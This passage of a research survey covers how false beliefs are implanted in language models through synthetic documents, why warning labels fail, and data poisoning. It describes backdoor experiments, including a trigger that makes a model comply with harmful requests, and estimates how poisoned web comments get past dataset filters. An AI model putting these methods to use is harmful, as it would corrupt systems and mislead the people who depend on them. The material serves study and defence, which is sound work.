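The researchers varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in the more plausible facts was already strong at 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious ones kept rising beyond that. For the plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents more times also worked. For one egregious fact, a supposed programming convention, belief was 80% when the model trained on 40,000 distinct documents but 50% when it trained for the same number of steps on 2,000.

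Models were better at applying a fact when their training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions had generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse on tasks that required them to apply the fact. This fits the reversal curse, because a model trained on the cake temperature only in statements about cake temperature has had little training in predicting anything else from it.

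Early documents contradicted the description in places, supported it vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the fact more clearly also greatly strengthened the model's belief in it, while making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

The apparent credibility of the sources had almost no effect on belief, whether the documents cited real experts and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues and Li and colleagues did find preferences for certain sources and styles, but in their experiments the source or style helped to predict which claims the rest of the data supported. Here all the synthetic documents agreed, so a famous name in one of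 them did not help the model predict what the others supported.

### A model that accepts any fact in a tag

Document training normally needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with one. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents that presupposed each of them. During training, they put a tag containing the fact in front of each document and computed the loss only on the document. Across these many facts, the model learned to write as if whatever was in the tag were true. They tagged some documents with true facts so that the model would not learn to take the tag as a sign of falsehood.

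They then put new facts in the tag. An answer counted as belief only if it used the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, did this 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. With false claims from two public collections, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

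A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the facts in the tag about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. But it usually said where the facts came from, and its belief rate without such mentions was at most 0.2, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag.

The beliefs were also less firm than those from training on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked the original and tag-trained versions of Qwen3-8B about a false fact in the tag, then asked whether they were sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. After this, the original model still asserted the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47%, while models trained on documents about one fact did so more often.

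A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, raised the figure to 55%. The researchers point out that this stage could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believed the fact.

They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a method that translates internal activations into words. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model's ten most prominent words included an average of 0.534 words such as "false" or "wrong", compared with 0.007 after a true fact. In the tag-trained model, the average after a false fact was 0.013. But in a separate test, training also lowered the signal for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may have become less likely to register falsehoods in general, at least when they appeared in the system prompt.

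### Real and invented things

Training on one false fact can affect a model's answers about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". They paired real things with invented ones of the same kind, such as the mineral olivine with the nonexistent mineral orrenite.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
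|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The middle row is an average over 25 models. They still recognized real things but were much more likely to accept names that nobody had used before. With well-known fiction such as Hogwarts, the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, so the damage was mainly to how they handled unfamiliar names. This is plausibly because each model had trained on thousands of documents that described something nonexistent as fact. The tag-trained model had seen many more falsehoods, but always after a tag, and its training also included ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag.

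Sutradhar and Roger trained each single-fact model on 10,000 documents. They do not mention adding web texts, which Slocum and colleagues did to limit side effects, so the damage might be smaller with that method.

### Where earlier knowledge resists

Slocum and colleagues had the most trouble implanting egregious facts. This was clearest when models had to choose between full true and false accounts shown side by side. Even after document training, models did not reliably choose the false one. On most of the tests, the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation in success. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, egregious facts were also a weak point, as were facts dated after the cutoff. The model had no earlier knowledge of these later events, so it tended to name the prompt as its source.

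The loss doesn't filter out implausible claims. If a model gives "450°F" a probability of 0.001, that answer adds 6.9 nats to the loss, ten times as much as if the probability were 0.5. An unlikely claim therefore creates more pressure to change the weights. Resistance to a false fact more likely comes from everything else the model has learned. Training on documents about an inverse-cube law can change how the model answers questions about gravity, but it still retains a lot of physics that fits only the inverse-square law, and it uses that to answer some questions instead.

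Earlier knowledge works as a partial consistency check, but it has large gaps. The original Llama model could state the real result of the Kansas vote, yet training on 40,000 documents displaced that knowledge. Chemistry gives good reasons to doubt that Roman concrete absorbs methane, but the model would have to apply them, and even explicit instructions to look for contradictions rarely changed an answer.

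Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the facts held at least as firmly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning, which could outweigh the advantage of their greater prior knowledge.

The check also compares new text only with what the model learned from older text. If most of the older text had contained a common misconception, the same resistance would presumably protect that misconception from correction. Even explicit warnings that the documents were false weakened belief only in the egregious facts, which the model's earlier training already contradicted.

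## Do labels and warnings in the training data help?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a developer who has to train a model on false text can protect the model by labeling the text as false. In their synthetic documents, such warnings protected the model only from the least plausible claims.

### What the warnings said

The researchers put warnings at the top of every document and then trained the model as before. One warning described each text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarized the false account and identified the false parts. A third, meant to be harder to overlook, described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

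The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the 450°F cakes, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Training on example conversations instead of documents gave similar results. A warning in the user's message worked slightly better than one in the assistant's reply, but again only for egregious claims.

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the warning and classified the contents as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on many of the facts as clearly machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. The researchers also first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about implanting beliefs with synthetic documents, the technique they were using, but the model still learned the false facts as firmly as before.

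### Telling the model to pretend

An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt, which gave the false account, said that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the system prompt after training, the model did not believe the false facts, even the plausible ones. (In the pretending test described earlier, the model had only a prompt and no such training.)

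The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. It completely prevented belief in egregious false claims, and models became much less likely to choose the false account when shown it beside the true one. But some belief in the more plausible false claims remained.

The researchers suggest that training with the instruction changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction to pretend probably matters in itself, because the longer warning also summarized the false account and didn't protect the plausible facts. If the instruction worked only because the system prompt already contained the false account, making the answers predictable and leaving the model little to learn, the longer warning would probably have protected those facts too.

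### Why a warning can fail in training

For a document that starts with a warning, the loss has two parts:

L = − log p(warning) − log p(body | warning)

If every document starts with the same warning, the model soon learns to predict the warning, and the loss on those words falls almost to zero. Nearly all of the loss then comes from the false claims, and it falls as the model gets better at predicting them. Neither part of the loss requires the model to answer a question about whether the claims are true.

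Suppose that every document with a warning says cakes bake at 450°F. A model could learn this as a fact about cakes or as something that only documents with warnings say. If it gives any remaining probability to 350°F, the losses at that point in the text are:

| What the model learned | Probability of 450°F after a warning | Probability of 450°F without one | Loss on a warned document (nats) | Loss on an unmarked document that says 350°F (nats) |
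|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Warned documents say 450°F | 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both models do equally well on the documents with warnings. The second does better only on unmarked documents that give the real temperature. If the training data contain few of these, the loss is only slightly lower for a model that keeps the false claim separate from everything else it has learned.

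When a model reads the same document in its context and someone then asks it a question, the warning helps it predict a good answer. During training, the model only has to predict the rest of the document, and the warning gives it no reason to expect the document to say 350°F. Someone asks the question only after training, when the warning is no longer in the model's context.

A side result from Slocum and colleagues fits this account. When they kept the marker on their synthetic documents but left out the ordinary web texts, models brought up the implanted subject more often in unrelated conversations. The models had learned from the web texts that unmarked text is rarely about that subject. But a random sample of web text seldom gives an oven temperature for cakes, so the models could hardly have learned from it that the claim was false.

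The account may also explain why warnings helped with egregious facts. The model had already learned from many ordinary documents that cakes bake at 350°F, and those documents could supply the missing contrast. The experiments didn't test this.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) guesses instead that the warning has too few tokens compared with the rest of the document. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the longer warning did no better than the short one on plausible facts. Penman also cites Harry Mayne and colleagues, who studied the problem in 2026 and named it Negation Neglect. They found that a model can learn to respect the warnings, but that this solution is unstable and further training moves the model away from it.

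### Why models know that Hogwarts is fictional

Language models can distinguish famous fiction from fact, even though they train on novels and fan stories that describe the fiction as real. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original model almost perfectly separated real things from well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Most novels carry no warning, so a model can learn from false text without treating it as true even when nothing labels it false. Any explanation of why warnings fail has to account for this.

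The difference probably comes from the variety of the other texts. Pretraining data include encyclopedia articles that call Hogwarts a fictional school, interviews with the author, film reviews, and lists of British schools that leave it out. A model that treated Hogwarts as real would predict these texts less accurately. Many of them also state that Hogwarts is fictional in the main text, which the model has to predict. The synthetic documents about hot ovens all assume the same false claim, and they come with no reviews or encyclopedia articles that treat it as invented.

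*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows in an artificial setting how such variety can help. Each subject had one correct attribute, but a small share of the training examples contained random wrong ones. If one statement in an example was true, the next was more likely to be true as well. A model could therefore predict the second attribute better by first detecting whether the text was truthful, and training favored doing so.

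The objection therefore limits the claim that labels fail but does not refute it. Labels can work when ignoring them would make the model worse at predicting other texts, as with a famous novel. There may be no such texts about a recent hoax or an obscure false claim. A direct test would add unlabeled documents stating the correct fact to the labeled false ones and measure how many are needed before the model treats the labeled claim as false.

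### Editing the gradient

Penman's solution leaves the documents unlabeled and changes what the model learns from them. Penman built a module called Goggles that adjusts the gradient, the weight changes calculated to reduce the loss, before the program applies them.

The model was Qwen3-8B, with LoRA again supplying the small set of added weights. For each document, training works as follows:

1. The model predicts the document's tokens, and the program computes the ordinary gradient.
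2. At each place where LoRA adds weights, a small network receives the activations going in, the gradient coming back, and the current output of the added weights.
3. From these, the network computes a correction, and the program adds it to the gradient.
4. The program updates the added weights with the corrected gradient.

After training, the program no longer needs the module, and the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model.

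The module first has to learn which corrections to make, so Penman trained it using about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 invented subjects. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the false account in its context along with a statement that it was fictional, and it answered questions accordingly, saying for example that a certain polymer does not exist. Another copy trained on the unlabeled documents through the module and then received the same questions without any label. Penman adjusted the module until the second copy's answers came close to the teacher's. Penman also included unrelated questions in the training to keep the model's other answers unchanged. The module thus learns to reproduce in the weights the effect that a warning already has in the model's context.

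Penman tested the module on subjects that it had not trained on. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and included Reddit threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Another set described an invented dentist in Portland. Two further tests used shorter training on 24 invented novelists and on 50 invented things from different fields. The table shows how often the models treated the false content as false:

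| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not run | not run |
| Module, "this is fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Module, "this is a safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The second row averages 9%, the figure Penman reports for documents marked as fictional. The 91% figure for the module appears to combine two versions. One presents the documents as fiction and averages 88%. The other presents them as test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and averages 95%.

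Warnings gave no consistent improvement over unmarked documents. They didn't help even with the outlandish claim about Sheeran, which is hard to reconcile with another study's finding that warnings weaken belief in egregiously false claims. The two studies used different models, documents and scoring, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

In-context distillation also trains the model to match a teacher that is told the content is fictional, but it does so directly, while the model learns the documents. It matched or beat the fiction version of the module in both tests where Penman ran it, though an appendix gives both methods 90% on Sheeran. Each new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers, whereas the module can be reused. For a single known falsehood, the simpler method may be enough. Its success also fits the account of the loss above, because the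 model is now trained to predict answers that treat the content as fictional.

The module did little measurable damage to other abilities. Models trained through it on the Sheeran documents scored 70% on TruthfulQA, the same as the original model, and 46% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 43% for the original.

These results come from one preprint on one small model. The margins of error cover only changes in document order for a single trained module, and the original Qwen model judged the answers in the two shorter tests. Preparing one module took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and it stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one it was prepared for (making the weight updates smaller). The module also can't detect falsehoods, so someone still has to know which documents are false. In the longer tests, Penman applied it only to the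 planted documents and let the model learn normally from the rest.

The same problem affects labels on behavior. Penman reports that when Mayne and colleagues trained a model on examples of misbehavior marked as forbidden, it adopted the behavior almost as often as a model trained on unmarked examples.

### Recording who said what

A more ambitious proposal is to treat ordinary text as a record of what people wrote, rather than as a description of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would do this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". Its presence in the training data shows that someone wrote it, but not that it is true.

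In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero propose that a program convert every text into one of two kinds of record before training. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record that a certain source made a statement at a certain time. For instance, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a true record that the Flat Earth Society claimed this in 2025.

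The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the model has to estimate because the data do not show it directly. "X is true" would be one possible explanation of why people said X, alongside others such as copying or deception. A user could then ask how probable X is, instead of how likely someone is to say it.

A simple calculation shows how this differs from counting documents. Suppose that X is as likely to be true as false, and that a source asserts X 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. After one such assertion, the probability of X is

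0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

A second, independent source that is equally reliable raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.75 to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90. If the second source only copied the first, the probability stays at 0.75. A model that reproduces frequencies would count both texts in either case. Doing better requires identifying which sources are reliable and which are independent, and this is much harder than the arithmetic.

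Adding "the Society claimed" to ordinary training text would probably not be enough, because a model trained to predict the next token could ignore the attribution as it ignores a warning. Scientist AI would also change the training goal from predicting the next token to estimating the probability that whole statements are true, given all the records. It would not normally start from an existing language model.

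The 2026 paper gives mathematical arguments for this design, but it only lists requirements for converting the texts and doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The arguments also assume that the truth of a claim is usually a better explanation of what many sources say than a separate explanation for each source. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise that experiments have to confirm, and they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on converted data as one source of evidence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

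Even a system that worked as intended could be wrong. If nearly every source repeats the same false claim and no measurement contradicts it, the best explanation of the evidence may be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues accept this and count a prediction as honest if it follows from the evidence, even when the evidence is insufficient.

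## How much false text does it take to corrupt a model?

The researchers who implanted false facts could add as many documents as they liked to the training data. An outsider who attempts data poisoning can usually only put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text.

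Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Other poisoning plants a false belief, which needs no trigger and can affect any answer on the subject. The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from an experiment with backdoors and doesn't directly apply to false beliefs.

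Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could alter web-scale datasets, for example by editing Wikipedia or by buying expired web addresses that a dataset still listed. An attacker might not need to add anything. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022) quotes researchers who found in 2021 that changing only the order of the training examples can poison a network.

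### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

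Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

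The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The malicious text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

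These are narrow behaviors, and the researchers say more complex ones may need more data. The largest model was also small compared with commercial systems. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether any of the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training.

### Why more clean text may not help

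Suppose that n documents continue a passage in one way and m continue it in another. As in the example of 70 documents against 30, the loss is lowest when the model gives the first continuation a probability of

n / (n + m)

If the passage contains a trigger that nobody else uses, m is zero. Adding billions of clean documents leaves it at zero, because none of them shows what normally follows the trigger.

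A common fact is different because additional clean text also contains additional correct statements of the fact. Suppose that one document in 100,000 states it correctly and an attacker adds 250 documents that state it falsely:

| Clean documents | Correct statements | False share for the common fact | Poisoned share after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 200 million | 2,000 | 11% | 100% |
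| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2% | 100% |

The attacker would need 10,000 false documents to match the correct statements in the last row. A false claim about a topic hardly anyone else writes about would behave more like the trigger.

The formula gives the probability a model would assign if it fitted the data perfectly. It doesn't account for how much repetition a model needs to learn a pattern at all, and 100 documents presumably failed because they provided too little repetition. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned examples.

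### Tests on facts that models already know

Nobody appears to have tested this difference directly, though several studies come close. A proper test would require training models from scratch on datasets of different sizes, each containing the same number of false statements about both well-known and obscure facts.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 established facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models chose the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The training text contained only these statements and stayed the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number. Surprisingly, the models' answers shifted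 more on concrete, frequently mentioned facts than on specialized ones.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per country, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. After 500, two small Qwen models each still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. The pretraining data almost certainly stated that Paris is the capital of France far more than 1,000 times. But the false statements came later, when the models were no longer being trained on those texts. The m in the formula may therefore depend mostly on the contrary text that a model is trained on at around the same time as the false text, which would make false text more damaging late in training.

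In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with passages that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how much more often the models favored that company. The increase was 11.1 percentage points for a model with 709 million parameters when 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned, and 9.5 points for one with 65 million parameters when the share was 0.01%. The larger model had a tenth of the smaller one's share of poisoned tokens but trained on about 11 times as much text, so the number of poisoned tokens was similar, about 284,000 for the larger model and 260,000 for the smaller.

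This suggests that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share for opinions too. But the match isn't always so close. Two other models in the same experiment each saw between 500,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, yet one shifted by 11.2 points and the other by 16.0. Ordinary web text also rarely compares the companies so directly, so the training data probably contained little that contradicted the planted opinions.

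Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, far more than the 250 used to plant a backdoor. One would expect a false fact to take more documents, but the two experiments used different models, stages of training and measures of success.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile with machine-written medical misinformation. In one case, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost US$5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted by Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*.

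The researchers judged harm through a clinical review in which the reviewers did not know which model had written each passage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the 4.8% refers to answers to adversarial prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how often an ordinary patient would see an error. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

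Tangermann writes that with this much poison "the entire thing falls apart". That overstates an increase of 4.8% with unchanged benchmark scores, though even a small increase matters in medicine. It is also unclear whether 2,000 false articles would have the same effect in a larger dataset, which would normally contain more accurate text about vaccines that could offset them.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch the errors after training, by comparing a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm.

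The knowledge graph allows the comparison with established facts that training lacks. The check works the same way whether an error came from poisoned data or hallucination. According to NYU Langone, where Alber's colleague Eric Oermann leads the work, the check can run on ordinary consumer hardware. But it can only be as good as the relationships in the database, and few subjects have a database as detailed as medicine's.

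### Filters and duplicates

Developers filter web text before they train on it, which removes some poisoned text by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker placed it in the public comments under web pages. They replaced comments in stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites.

They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. The share of all pages that could carry a planted comment into the training data was therefore

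0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training dataset whose filters the researchers used. To get 250 documents into the data at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that the stored copies don't show, and other developers use different filters.

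The filters removed most of the poison, but they hardly distinguished it from ordinary comments, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments got through. The filters work on whole pages, and none of them checks whether a statement is true. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

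Removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived. This makes sense because two pages with the same comment under different articles are not duplicates.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Rewriting cleans up text that looks wrong, so it can leave plausible false claims in place.

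### Training after the poison

Later training can weaken a planted opinion. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on ordinary, unpoisoned examples of helpful answers, a step called instruction tuning. At the highest dose of poison, the shift towards the favored company fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest.

False facts were more persistent in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. When they continued training on text that didn't mention the affected countries, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about those countries restored the correct answers. To test whether this training also restored the models' ability to use those answers, the researchers had the models play a guessing game. A fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to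 questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?"

In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced true ones during the poisoning. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. With models that had never been trained on the false statements but received the same correction, the program picked the true capital 88.4% of the time. Its wrong picks were rarely the planted capital, because the poisoned models' answers to the questions had become almost random. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the program's score after correction was 82.7%. The 10.8% result comes from three runs with one type of model, so it may not be typical, but it shows that asking for the corrected fact is a poor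 test of whether a repair has worked.

### Tracing an answer to its source

A developer who notices a suspicious answer can search the training data for the text that caused it and remove that text before retraining. This requires someone to notice the answer and a complete record of the data. Few studies have measured how well this works against poisoning, but another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments shows one difficulty.

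During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. After models were trained on the false posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires included arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183. Others included 133, 18 or 13.

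A search for "13 people were arrested for arson" would not find those words in the posts, because the model had learned the story but made up the number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false story even with the correct number, 24. A search by meaning might find the posts, but it would also return accurate reports about the same fires.

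### Campaigns to poison AI

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to make AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Some participants see this as a form of protest.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how these campaigns have affected any commercial model. The 250-document result supports them less than it may appear to, because those documents taught the models one response to one trigger, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. To make a model worse in general, a campaign would have to compete with ordinary text on every subject. Participants who each invent their own errors would also contradict one another, and scattered errors have less influence than a consistent falsehood. If they post nonsense instead, filtering and rewriting may remove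 much of it.

A group that repeated one plausible falsehood about an obscure subject would have a better chance, because little other text would contradict it. That could mislead people who ask about the subject, but it would hardly make ChatGPT useless. The false pages could have an effect much sooner if a chatbot finds them in a web search while answering a question. TechRadar also warns of collateral damage, which would include people who come across the pages directly.

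## Why do language models state things that no document said?

Removing every falsehood from the training data would not stop a language model from inventing things. *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The training data are unlikely to contain three different wrong birthdays for him, so the model almost certainly made up at least some of these dates.

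### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison. But no rule gives a person's birthday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication date of *The Shining* as another example of a fact that a model can learn only from text that states it.

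The argument then estimates how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that birthday. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining data lacked that birthday. The removed statement is almost equivalent to a new one from the same sources, so about 20% of new statements should concern birthdays that the data lack. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

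Suppose people ask the model about birthdays in the same proportions. About 20% of their questions will be about a birthday missing from its training data. If the model gives a specific date, as its training text does, it has to pick one of 365 and will almost always be wrong. The model may well have learned the birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how many are missing.

*Why language models hallucinate* turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

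error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, it gives:

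| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The bound guarantees nothing when there is little data, but it comes close to s when there is a lot. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so with a lot of data the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

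The proof assumes that every training statement is true and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real training data contain errors and state the same fact in many ways, and the researchers expect both to raise the error rate further.

### Writing valid statements and recognizing them

The 2025 paper derives its results from a more general link between producing statements and classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are plausible errors, chosen evenly from all E of them. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

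error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements.

The factor of 2 appears because each type of statement makes up half the test. Twice the test's error rate therefore equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Both contribute to errors in writing:

- Each error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E. If it accepts 10% of all the errors, it will write one of them more than 10% of the time.
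- If it rejects 10% of the valid statements, about 10% of what a calibrated model writes will also be below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors.

Calibration here means that text to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold makes up the same share of the model's output as of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the shares differed, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would reduce the loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

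The proof applies regardless of the type of network or whether it predicts one word at a time. It also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts, such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and reliably counts them correctly.

### Invented references

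In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory by training models on data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes the results as matching the theory's prediction that models invent more when more facts appear only once. But the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treat it as qualitative. The formula would poorly predict the error rate of a particular commercial model.

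The theory also doesn't explain why models cite articles and books that don't exist, which is one of the best-known kinds of invention. Kalai and Vempala point out that a real publication usually appears many times, in other papers, on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. They therefore find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

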